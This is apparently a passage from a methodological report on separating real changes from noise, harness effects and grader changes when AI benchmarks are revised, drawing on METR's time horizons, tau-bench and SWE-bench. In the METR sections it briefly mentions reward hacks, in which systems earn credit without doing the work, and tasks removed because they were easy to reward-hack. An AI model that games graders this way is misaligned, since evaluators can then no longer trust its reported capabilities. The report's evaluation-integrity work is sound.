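Two kinds of variation make the effect of a revision harder to measure. *Run-to-run noise* is the variation in a system's score when the same test is repeated. A *system-specific shift* occurs when the revision helps some systems more than others. Running each system more times reduces only the run-to-run noise.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the noise on SWE-bench Verified. They ran every combination of three models, two harnesses and two temperature settings ten times, which gave 60,000 attempts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to zero did not remove the noise, because tiny numerical differences still changed a word early in an attempt and led the agent to take different steps.

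A shift is the difference between two noisy scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the shift has one of about 2.1, so a system run once on each version can easily appear to move by two points when nothing has changed. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs for each score being compared, and a one-point difference takes 36. These figures come from a benchmark of 500 tasks. Scores on a benchmark with 50 similar tasks would be about three times as noisy.

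Now suppose that an evaluator has repeated every run so often that the noise is negligible, and the shifts still vary between systems with a standard deviation of 4 points. The 95% interval for the mean shift is

± t × 4 / √n,

where n is the number of bridge systems and t is a multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is larger for small samples.

| Bridge systems | 95% interval for the mean shift |
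|---|---|
| 3 | ±9.9 points |
| 5 | ±5.0 points |
| 8 | ±3.3 points |
| 14 | ±2.3 points |
| 30 | ±1.5 points |

METR re-estimated 14 of 33 models when it introduced version 1.1. The table assumes that the bridge systems are a random sample of the systems whose scores people will convert, which is optimistic because the bridge set is limited to systems that still run. The table also covers only the mean shift. Even if that were known exactly, a single system's shift would differ from it by more than about 8 points one time in twenty.

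With noise included, the variance of the estimated mean shift is

(V + 2s² / r) / n,

where V is the variance of the system-specific shifts, s is the standard deviation between runs, and r is the number of runs of each system on each version. Only n divides both terms. Suppose that s is 1.5 and the budget allows 50 runs. Five systems with five runs on each version give an interval of about ±5.1 points, while 25 systems with one run on each version give ±1.9. For estimating the mean shift, another system is always worth more than another repeat at the same price. Repeats become useful when there are no more suitable systems, or when a claim depends on one particular system. A few systems also need repeats so that the evaluator can tell how much of the variation is noise.

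The number of systems needed depends on the claim. An interval of ±5 points is narrow enough to show whether a 40-point rise is real, but too wide for a 3-point rise. Checking whether the shift between versions changes with the score takes more systems than estimating the average shift. Costa calculated that a test with seven systems could reliably detect a slope only if it differed from 1 by about 25%, and that detecting a 10% difference would take roughly 23 to 31 systems with the same noise and spread of scores. Choosing systems whose scores are further apart reduces the number needed.

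### How much the harness matters

The 4 points in the table are an assumption. How much shifts really vary depends on what changed, and a change of harness seems especially likely to affect systems unevenly. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed nearly 30,000 attempts by 54 models in 13 harnesses, on nine agent benchmarks. They estimated how much of the variation in results came from the model, the task, the harness and the combinations of these, and then worked out how reliably each benchmark ranks models:

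reliability = M / (M + MT/t + MH/h + R/(t × h)).

M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. MT is the variance from different models doing well on different tasks, MH is the equivalent for harnesses, and R is the remaining variance. The benchmark has t tasks and uses h harnesses. A reliability of 1 means the ranking would stay the same with new tasks and harnesses of the same kind, and 0 means the ranking is all noise.

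Rankings of complete systems, each a model with its harness, had reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99, while rankings of the models alone had reliabilities between 0.15 and 0.84. Adding tasks would barely improve the model rankings, because much of their error comes from models performing relatively better with some harnesses than others, and only testing with more harnesses reduces that error. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise a benchmark's reliability by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web-browsing tasks, it would rise from 0.148 to 0.153.

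Hardy and colleagues also estimated how well two harnesses agree in ranking the same models on the same tasks. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. These figures are rough because most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses. The 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.58. Still, replacing the harness of a benchmark like Online-Mind2Web could change how models rank on it, and five bridge systems would give a poor estimate of the average shift. Fewer bridge systems would probably be enough for a benchmark like CORE-Bench Hard.

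The study treats each reasoning-effort setting of a model as a separate model. A bridge system likewise needs to be a named release at a stated setting, with both kept the same across the two benchmark versions.

### Eight systems on a limited budget

Suppose the maintainers of WorkBench plan another revision in early December 2026 and can run at most eight bridge systems. Styles and Miller published the scores below for the current version.

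| System | Score | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77% | An early reasoning model; OpenAI closes it on 11 December, so it runs first |
| GPT-4o | 69% | Answers directly and dates from 2024; closes on 14 January |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 49% | Fills the gap in the lower middle of the range; closes on 1 April |
| Claude Fable 5 | 98% | The top of the range and the end point of the published trend |
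| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | A strong system from a third developer |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88% | The best open-weight model tested, close to the closed leaders |
| Qwen3.5 | 71% | Open-weight, with nearly the same score as GPT-4o, which allows a comparison of open and closed |
| Mistral Small 4 | 38% | Open-weight, and the lowest-scoring system that is likely to remain available |

At Styles and Miller's estimated prices, running each system once on both versions would cost about $830 if the new version costs the same to run. Claude Fable 5 accounts for $490 of that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% at about half the price, but the published trend ends with Fable 5, so Fable 5 is probably worth the extra money. Running the three open-weight models four more times would add about $170 and give a first estimate of how much scores vary between runs.

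If the new version isn't ready by 11 December, Claude Haiku 4.5, which scores 75%, can replace o3. Anthropic's earliest retirement date for Haiku 4.5 has passed, but the model is still active and Anthropic would have to give 60 days' notice before retiring it. GPT-4, the first model in the published trend, is missing because it has been shut down. GPT-4o is the oldest of the eight, and its score is 12 points above GPT-4's 57% on the corrected tasks.

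## Running both versions and separating the causes of a shift

The difference between a bridge system's scores on the old and new versions is the total effect of the revision. Most revisions change several things at once, most commonly the set of tasks and the harness. To find out which change moved the scores, a maintainer has to run combinations of old and new components that will never appear on a leaderboard.

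### Four scores for one system

In the invented example from the first section, a revision raised Alder's score from 50 to 58. Suppose the revision changed both the tasks and the harness. The maintainer then completes a *two-by-two design* by running Alder on the old tasks with the new harness and on the new tasks with the old harness.

| Alder's score | Old harness | New harness | Harness effect |
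|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 50 | 56 | +6 |
| New tasks | 49 | 58 | +9 |
| Task effect | −1 | +2 | |

Each effect has two values, because the effect of a new harness can depend on the tasks and the other way round. The difference between the two values is the *interaction*:

(58 − 49) − (56 − 50) = 3.

The new harness raises Alder's score by three points more on the new tasks than on the old ones, perhaps because some of the new tasks take many steps and the old harness cut long attempts short. The total shift of 8 points is the task effect with the old harness (−1), plus the harness effect on the old tasks (+6), plus the interaction (+3). Averaging the two values of each effect gives 7.5 points for the harness and 0.5 for the tasks, which also total 8. These averages are a fair summary when the interaction is small. When it is large, they don't describe any combination that anyone ran,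 and it is better to publish all four scores.

The interaction is also the hardest part to measure, since it combines four noisy scores. Bjarnason and colleagues found a median standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on SWE-bench Verified. If each of the four scores varies that much, the interaction has a standard deviation of 3 points, so an interaction of 3 points from single runs could easily be chance. Averaging nine runs in each cell would reduce the interaction's standard deviation to 1 point, and the same result would be fairly convincing.

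### Keeping everything else the same

The design only works if the four cells differ only in tasks and harness, so they need the same release, settings, time limits and token limits. Equal token limits can still allow unequal numbers of steps, because a harness that resends the whole conversation at every step may reach the limit much sooner than one that summarises it. The maintainer has to decide whether to match tokens or steps and record the choice. If the revision changes a limit, as MLE-bench's did by lengthening the timeout, that limit is a third factor. The maintainer should either test it separately or state that they are counting it as part of the harness.

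Providers may also change something between runs. Running the two harnesses in random order over the same days spreads the effect of such changes evenly between them.

The people who check the results can also affect the scores. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes METR's routine for measuring time horizons. METR launches six runs of each task, restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, and checks whether the system had enough tokens. Reviewers then look for *reward hacks*, in which a system gets credit without doing the work, and re-score those runs. A reviewer who is stricter with one harness than the other will create a difference between their scores, so reviewers should ideally not know which harness produced a run.

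Finally, the maintainer should compare results task by task. Tasks vary widely in difficulty, which makes any average score an uncertain measure of what a system can do in general. But if the same system attempts the same task with both harnesses, subtracting one result from the other removes most of the effect of the task's difficulty. A *paired t-test* checks whether the average of these per-task differences is further from zero than chance would explain.

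### The 50% time horizon

METR's January 2026 revision of its time horizons is a good case for this design, because METR changed the tasks and the harness together and published enough results to partly separate their effects.

To find out how long a task takes a person, METR usually pays skilled people to attempt it and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the remaining tasks it relies on estimates. An AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve for the system's chance of success p on a task that takes a person time t:

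p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the value of t at which the formula gives a 50% chance of success. With h at 94 minutes and β at 1, for example, the system has an 80% chance on tasks that take a person 23.5 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks that take a person a little over six hours. The system itself usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

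METR gets an interval for h by drawing task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, refitting the curve, and repeating this many times. The interval therefore reflects chance in which tasks were included in the suite as well as in the individual runs.

### What version 1.1 changed

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. METR added 73 tasks. It also removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because a description was confusing, a scoring function had errors or a task was easy to reward-hack. The 102 unchanged tasks make up 60% of the old suite and 45% of the new one. Of the updated tasks, 27 had a new definition, 13 had a new estimate of the human time, and 13 had both. A new estimate of the human time changes a system's time horizon even if nobody runs the system again.

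The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for strong systems. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper limit fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks, compared with 6 of the 14 before, so the narrower intervals depend on task lengths that METR mostly estimated.

At the same time, METR moved from Vivaria, software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework. It re-estimated horizons for 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available or had been well behind the leaders when they were released, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness's tool-call handling. METR's announcement lists horizons on both versions for seven models, in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

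| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
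| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

The weakest models' horizons got shorter and the stronger models' got longer. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on version 1.0 and 91 times as long on version 1.1. Costa's slope of 1.2 describes the same widening gap.

The cause is fairly clear for one model. METR ran the March 2023 GPT-4 on the new tasks shortly before OpenAI withdrew it, using Vivaria, the same harness as before. Its 35% fall must therefore come from the new tasks and chance, not the harness.

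### o3 in all four cells

METR ran three models on both suites with both harnesses. The results for o3, again in minutes, are the most instructive.

| o3's 50% time horizon | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 (49 to 171) | 78 (39 to 150) |
| New tasks | 116 (72 to 192) | 119 (73 to 201) |

(METR's main list gives 121 minutes for the last cell, a difference too small to matter here.)

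Ratios suit time horizons better than differences, because the curve depends on the ratio of t to h. On the old tasks, moving to Inspect lowered o3's horizon by 17%. On the new tasks it raised it by 3%. The task effect also has two values, +23% in Vivaria and +53% in Inspect. The interaction is the ratio of the two harness effects,

(119/116) / (78/94) ≈ 1.24,

and a value of 1 would mean no interaction at all.

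Someone with only three of these cells would have confidently explained o3's change from 94 minutes to 119, but the explanation would have depended on which cell was missing. Without the 116, the harness appears to have lowered o3's score by 17% and the new tasks appear to have raised it by 53%. Without the 78, the new tasks appear to have raised it by 23%, with almost no effect from the harness.

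The intervals are wide enough that the interaction could be noise, and METR's announcement gives no interval for the interaction itself. A real interaction would also be a little strange, since most of the old tasks are still in the new suite. Inspect may have lowered o3's scores mainly on tasks that METR later repaired or removed, or the runs on the new suite may have been luckier. o3's results on the 102 common tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

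The other two models behaved differently. When METR changed the harness, GPT-4o fell 35% on the old tasks, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and from 6 minutes to 5 on the new ones. METR rounded those last two figures to whole minutes, so the second fall could be anywhere from 0% to 31%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed between 56 and 59 minutes in all four combinations of tasks and harness. If it had been the only bridge system, METR might have concluded that the revision had no effect.

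### The paired tests

METR also compared the two harnesses on the old tasks with five models.

| Old tasks | Vivaria | Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | +5% |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | −7% |

METR ran a paired t-test on each model's success rates. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and METR suspects that Vivaria's prompts and tools suited them slightly better. The other three models showed no significant difference.

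A 17% change passed the test and a 34% change did not because the test uses the average difference over all tasks, while a strong model's horizon depends heavily on the few longest tasks. A handful of extra successes on those tasks can lengthen the horizon a lot. The interval for Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon in Inspect, for example, runs from 71 to 437 minutes. A maintainer who wants to detect a harness effect should therefore test the success rates first and treat the change in the headline number as a rougher guide to the effect's size.

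METR also compared the two harnesses on each task, across models. Scores were higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31. If each harness were equally likely to produce the higher score, a split that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, but METR attributes it mainly to GPT-4o and o3. Only three tasks individually showed a significant difference between harnesses, and METR found no systematic pattern in the outliers.

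METR concludes that the harness explains a relatively small share of the changes in its estimates. The evidence is good on the new suite, where none of the three models' estimates changed much, but weaker on the old tasks. If we treat the five changes above as a sample, the average harness effect is about −6%, with a 95% interval from −33% to +31%. The two largest changes in METR's list, GPT-5's rise of 55% and the November 2023 GPT-4's fall of 57%, belong to models without published results in the other two cells, so nobody can divide those changes between tasks and harness.

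### A faster trend from the same systems

METR is best known for its trend line of horizons against release dates. The slope is usually given as a *doubling time*, the number of days in which the leading horizon doubles. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on version 1.0 and 131 days on version 1.1.

METR describes this as progress about 20% more rapid, but the size of the change depends on how it is expressed. The doubling time fell 21%, from 165 days to 131, while the growth rate rose 26%, from 2.2 doublings per year to 2.8. For forecasters who extend the trend, the effect on horizons matters most. Horizons multiply by 4.6 each year with the old doubling time and by 6.9 with the new one, which makes them 21 or 48 times as long after two years.

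The trend line became steeper because the estimates for the old GPT-4 models fell and the estimate for GPT-5 rose, which doesn't mean that AI development sped up in January 2026. METR warns that it fitted the two trends to slightly different sets of models, since it had re-estimated fewer of them. This seems to matter little, because a straight line fitted to only the seven models listed above, on a logarithmic scale against release date, gives a doubling time of about 174 days on version 1.0 and 138 days on version 1.1, which is again 21% shorter.

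METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. It prefers the new suite and accepts that the quantity being measured has changed a little. This is a reasonable choice, but neither 165 nor 131 is simply the correct growth rate, because they were measured on somewhat different sets of tasks.

METR's longer series, which goes back to 2019, has a doubling time of 196 days on both version 1.0 and version 1.1. But METR could not run GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new version, so it *stitched* their old horizons to new ones for later models. The earliest points strongly influence the slope of the line, so keeping them fixed limited how much the doubling time could change. METR also notes that the new points fit a straight line slightly less well.

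Combining results from the two versions could hide a change in the long trend. About twelve and a half doublings separate GPT-2 from Claude Opus 4.5 on that trend. The November 2023 GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half on the new version. If GPT-2's had halved, there would be one more doubling in the same period, and the doubling time would be roughly 180 days instead of 196. GPT-2's horizon would probably have changed less, because it depends on very short tasks and all of METR's additions came from HCAST, its collection of longer ones. Still, the unchanged 196 days is weak evidence that the revision didn't affect the long trend, and anyone quoting it should say which data points come from the old version.

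### Overlapping intervals

METR points out that most of the new horizons lie within the old intervals. So does the new post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, though only just, since the old interval ran from 129 to 211 days. METR cautions that those intervals show how far an estimate might move with an entirely new set of tasks, so the overlap doesn't establish that the two versions agree. The two suites share many tasks, and an unlucky choice of those shared tasks would push both estimates in the same direction, so it can't explain why they differ.

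The variance of the difference between two estimates is

a² + b² − 2ρab,

where a and b are their standard errors and ρ is the correlation between them. On a logarithmic scale the two doubling times differ by 0.23, and their published intervals imply standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.10. If the suites were unrelated, ρ would be 0 and the gap would be 1.4 standard errors, which is unremarkable. If ρ were 0.5 the gap would be 2 standard errors, and if it were 0.8 it would be 3.1. Nobody has published the correlation, but with 102 common tasks and another 53 in altered form it could well be high.

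An analyst can randomly redraw the data many times, using the same common tasks for both versions in each redraw, then refit both trends and record the difference between them. The spread of those differences gives an interval for the effect of the revision.

Overlapping intervals can be misleading, as the results for o3 on the old tasks show. Its intervals of 49 to 171 minutes in Vivaria and 39 to 150 in Inspect overlap almost completely, but the paired test found a significant difference in success rates because it compared the harnesses on identical tasks.

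### A correction to the statistics

On 3 March 2026 METR changed its time horizons again because it had found a mistake in the statistical model. This time the tasks, harness and outputs stayed the same.

METR's software fits a system's curve by finding the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. Until March, it also subtracted a penalty proportional to β², a technique called *regularization*, which discourages extreme values. The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. A strong system succeeds on most of the suite, so its curve crosses 50% among the longest tasks, and flattening the curve moves that crossing to even longer tasks. METR found that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

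The statistical model is thus a third factor, alongside the tasks and the harness. Two options for each give eight combinations, but the AI system has to be run only for the four pairings of tasks and harness, because an analyst can fit both statistical models to the same stored results. There is therefore no reason to leave out any of the eight combinations.

The January figures for version 1.1, including all those in this section, predate the correction. The correction lowers the horizons of strong models more than those of weak ones, so on its own it should lengthen the 131-day doubling time somewhat. METR kept the name "Time Horizon 1.1", so anyone comparing two copies of the 1.1 data also has to check their dates. In August 2026, an explanatory answer on METR's results page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, close to its version 1.0 value, although version 1.1 had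 put it at 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

Horizons near the top of the suite are especially sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours after the correction, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. When METR altered the results so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell to 9 hours despite the better performance. Removing those few failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent horizons by up to 35%.

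The trend is more robust than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling errors in the human times. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%, but no variation changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. This makes sense because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. The January revision shortened the doubling time by 21% because it affected weak and strong models differently.

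The scale may also be a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty hardly rises, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both GPT-4 models in METR's list have horizons in this range, where a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. That might partly explain why their horizons fell so far, and it is another reason to compare success rates as well as horizons.

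### The tasks of November 2026

Version 1.1 soon became unable to measure the longest time horizons reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* explained that the tasks used to estimate the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. Since May, METR's results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from newer tasks in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. The summary also says that horizons doubled every four months in the original plot.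 That figure is much closer to the 131 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023 than to the original March 2025 trend's doubling time of about seven months.

Moving to longer and more open-ended tasks is a larger change than the one in January, so the January comparison can't be used to convert scores between version 1.1 and the new suite. The strongest current systems would be poor choices for linking the two suites, because their horizons are too long for version 1.1 to measure. The most useful systems for this would have horizons of a few hours on version 1.1, provided they can still complete some of the new tasks.

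## Scoring stored outputs again with a new grader

When METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026, it could recalculate its time horizons from results it already had. Similarly, when a benchmark's grader changes, the new grader can score stored outputs. Both graders score the same work, so run-to-run noise in the AI systems can't affect the comparison. But if the re-grading is faulty, the new score alone may not reveal the fault.

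### When stored outputs are enough

Re-grading stored outputs is enough if the revision changes only the grading, as correcting an answer key does, and the record contains everything the new grader needs. It may not be enough when a suite of software tests is replaced. If agents could run the old tests while they worked, they might have written different code with the new ones.

Re-grading can't cover many of the repairs in version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench either. The maintainers rewrote one task so that it used the PostgreSQL database consistently. The largest score gains came from tasks that agents had failed because something outside the task had changed, the computing resources were wrong, or the instructions were faulty.

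Re-grading also cannot correct the score of a run in which the system had an unfair advantage. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton University project, runs many agents on shared benchmarks. According to its *TAU-bench Airline* page, HAL removed all results from one harness in December 2025, whose demonstration file contained examples from the test set.

Sometimes the outputs weren't stored. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta builds coding benchmarks from its engineers' past work. An AI model grades each agent's code from 0 to 100 by comparing it with the change the engineers made. The team later wanted to test deliberately broken graders on the same agent code, but it hadn't stored that code, so it had to run the agents again, on new tasks and with a newer harness and a newer top model. In the first runs, the original grader had separated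 stronger from weaker models by the required margin. In the new runs, it did so for only three of five pairs, and too much had changed at once to identify the exact cause.

### Coding the same deaths twice

Official statisticians have been re-grading stored records for decades. A doctor lists on a death certificate the conditions that led to the death. Coders, or more often software, then choose one underlying cause using the rules of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The certificate is like a stored output, and the rules are like a grader. The United States switched from the ninth revision (ICD-9) to the tenth (ICD-10) for deaths from 1999 onwards.

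To measure the effect, Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, applied ICD-10 to 1,852,671 certificates from 1996 that already had an ICD-9 code. For each cause they calculated a *comparability ratio*:

C = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.6982. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions, so a certificate that lists both a stroke and pneumonia now usually counts as a stroke death. The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.5536, because ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis and classified terms such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" elsewhere. Without the ratios, the 1999 figures would have seemed to show a sharp fall in pneumonia deaths and a sharp rise in Alzheimer's deaths.

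*Comparability ratio*, a page from the US public health agency CDC, gives the final ratios as 0.6974 and 1.5812. To compare 1998 with 1999, an analyst multiplies the 1998 death rate by the ratio, so a pneumonia rate of 30 under ICD-9 becomes about 21 (30 × 0.6974).

A ratio can be close to 1 even when the new rules reclassified many deaths. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, but many deaths had moved into the category from pneumonia while others had moved out, some to HIV. A benchmark score can likewise stay the same after a re-grade because new passes cancel out new failures.

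Ratios can also go out of date. Doctors were writing "Alzheimer's-type dementia" on more certificates every year, so Anderson and colleagues estimated that the Alzheimer's ratio would be at least 1.69 for 1998 deaths and perhaps 1.8 or 1.9 for 1999 deaths. CDC also warns that the ratios may not suit particular age, race or sex groups. A correction measured on last year's AI systems could also fail if this year's systems make different mistakes, so re-grading each system's own outputs is safer than multiplying its score by an average factor.

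Double coding exposed faults in the new grader too. The ICD-10 software had misclassified some deaths from tuberculosis and hepatitis. ICD-10 also counted a road death as a motor vehicle accident only if the certificate made clear that a motor vehicle was involved, which gave a ratio of 0.8527. The ratio rose to 0.9754 when US officials decided to count any vehicle accident on a highway or road.

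The software rejected about 20% of the certificates, and people had coded only a few of those by the time of the report. Rare causes and deaths from surgical complications were common among the rejected certificates, so the report gives no ratios for causes that the sample represented poorly. Outputs that a new AI grader can't process are probably unusual too, so leaving them out may bias the comparison.

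### Reproduce first, then count what changed

The first step in a re-grade is to run the old grader on the stored outputs and check that it reproduces the published scores. If it doesn't, files may be missing or the software may have changed. Without this check, the maintainer would attribute the resulting difference in scores to the new grader.

Liu's audit of agent leaderboards shows why rescoring stored outputs can be difficult. In τ-bench, an agent helps a simulated customer and may change a database. The grader carries out a reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's. A bug also makes the grader add the reference actions to the record of the agent's actions. Liu found such actions in 68% of the 2,334 airline records that HAL published. Replaying the recorded actions unchanged reproduced the recorded result in only 70% of the records whose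 reference solution had at least two relevant actions. Removing the grader's actions first raised this to 92%.

The next step is to apply the new grader, preferably testing its code and its answer key separately. The maintainer then counts the failures that became passes (gains, g) and the passes that became failures (losses, l). With N outputs,

change in score = (g − l) / N,

share of verdicts changed = (g + l) / N.

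Suppose that 500 outputs produce 30 gains and 20 losses. The score rises by only 2 points, but 10% of the verdicts have changed. If the grader is ordinary code that always gives the same output the same verdict, the 2-point rise is exact for these outputs and needs no significance test. A test is useful for predicting whether the new grader would also raise scores on other tasks. *McNemar's test* calculates how often gains and losses would be at least this unequal if each were equally likely. For 30 gains and 20 losses, that is about one time in five, so the evidence for such a prediction is weak.

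Finally, someone has to read the cases where the verdict changed, ideally without knowing which grader passed them. Patterns in these cases often point to a cause. When engineers at Meta reviewed 58 of their AI grader's verdicts, they rated 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader had failed the output on a task whose description left out details the grader required. In that situation it makes sense to fix the tasks, which requires new runs. Reading some unchanged verdicts also helps, because two graders can make the same mistake.

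A new grader can change scores substantially. When Masters and colleagues varied only how they scored the same benchmark outputs, results shifted by up to 20.9 percentage points. On τ-bench, whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher depended on the grader. On MLE-bench, the pass rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3% when the definition of a pass changed.

### Three re-grades of τ²-bench

τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, has a command for re-grading saved conversations so that old results remain comparable. Liu tested it with four versions of the grading software, and three sets of tasks gave very different results.

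The developers handled the banking tasks well. They warned in the changelog for release 1.0.1 that banking scores from before and after it were not comparable, and said that their grading fixes would only raise scores, apart from one corrected answer. Liu re-graded five sets of results and found that no pass became a failure. But a correction that never lowers a score can still change the ranking, because some systems gain more from it than others. Among the leaderboard's 17 submissions, 4 of the 136 pairs swapped order, and Gemini 3 Flash rose from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

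Liu also re-graded four older sets of airline results under the criteria that release 1.0.0 had changed without a comparability warning. Of the 800 verdicts, 77 changed, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, and the models' scores changed by between −7 and +2.5 points. Anyone who re-graded one model and took another's score from the old leaderboard would be comparing scores from two different graders.

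The telecom re-grade failed. In some of these tasks the agent works in *solo mode*, without a simulated customer, and the grader must recreate that setup before replaying the agent's actions. The software recognised solo mode by looking for one agent name. Four sets of results used a slightly different name, so the software rebuilt the environment without the customer's tools, and every action that needed one of those tools returned a "not found" message. Release 1.0.1 had made replay more tolerant of such mismatches, so the command printed warnings, carried on and returned a score. The four scores fell by 0.59 to 0.82, with the largest drop from 0.99 to 0.17.

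Liu confirmed the cause with another set of results, which used the recognised name and kept its original score. A volunteer has written a fix, but the developers had not adopted it by 3 November 2026. An 82-point drop is large enough to look suspicious, but if the same fault had affected only one task in twenty, the drop would have been about four points, and a maintainer could easily have mistaken it for the effect of stricter grading.

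### Conversations that nobody graded

HAL runs the original τ-bench airline tasks with more than one harness, including Tool Calling, which was written for the benchmark, and the Generalist, which is meant to handle any kind of task. Liu compared these two using nine models and the 41 tasks whose solutions read or change the database. The Generalist's published success rate was 13 points lower than Tool Calling's, which suggests that a general-purpose agent does worse at customer service.

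However, τ-bench grades a conversation only if the agent transfers the customer to a human colleague or the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and quit without waiting for a reply, so only 51% of its conversations were graded, compared with 98% of Tool Calling's. HAL stored the ungraded conversations as failures.

Liu graded the rest from the stored records. The Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap, while Tool Calling's barely changed. Some of the new passes mean little, because on tasks that only require looking something up, the benchmark passes any agent that leaves the database unchanged. But the same rule had already applied to Tool Calling. On tasks that require a change to the database, the Generalist rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passing conversations contained the required change. Among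 the 27 runs, 48 of the 351 pairs swapped order. Each model's result rests on only 40 to 82 Generalist conversations, so the small gaps that remain for individual models are uncertain.

Liu reported the problem on 3 September 2026, along with two others. By 7 October HAL's maintainers had reproduced all three in their own archive and added notices to the leaderboard. The airline page now describes the Generalist's scores as a lower bound that is not directly comparable with Tool Calling's. The maintainers responded quickly and openly, but as of early November they had not changed the published scores or archived records. Liu's first report also needed correcting because his rule for recognising graded conversations had missed 73 of them.

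Other evaluation projects have probably had such problems too, but HAL is unusual in publishing enough for an outsider to find them. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating AI systems, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score.

### Replacing an AI judge

Many benchmarks use a language model as the grader, often called an *AI judge*. Maintainers may want a newer judge, or may need one because the old one is about to become unavailable. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) point out in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that if scores then change, the new judge may be more accurate, it may have different biases, or the software may be misreading the new judge's answers.

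A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with known correct verdicts or human judgments on four datasets. Successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, from M2 to M2.7, showed no reliable improvement. On one dataset, M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers it was comparing swapped places.

There is good evidence that a new judge changes the general level of scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judges grade 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The study included five changes from an older judge to a newer one.

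| Change of judge | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
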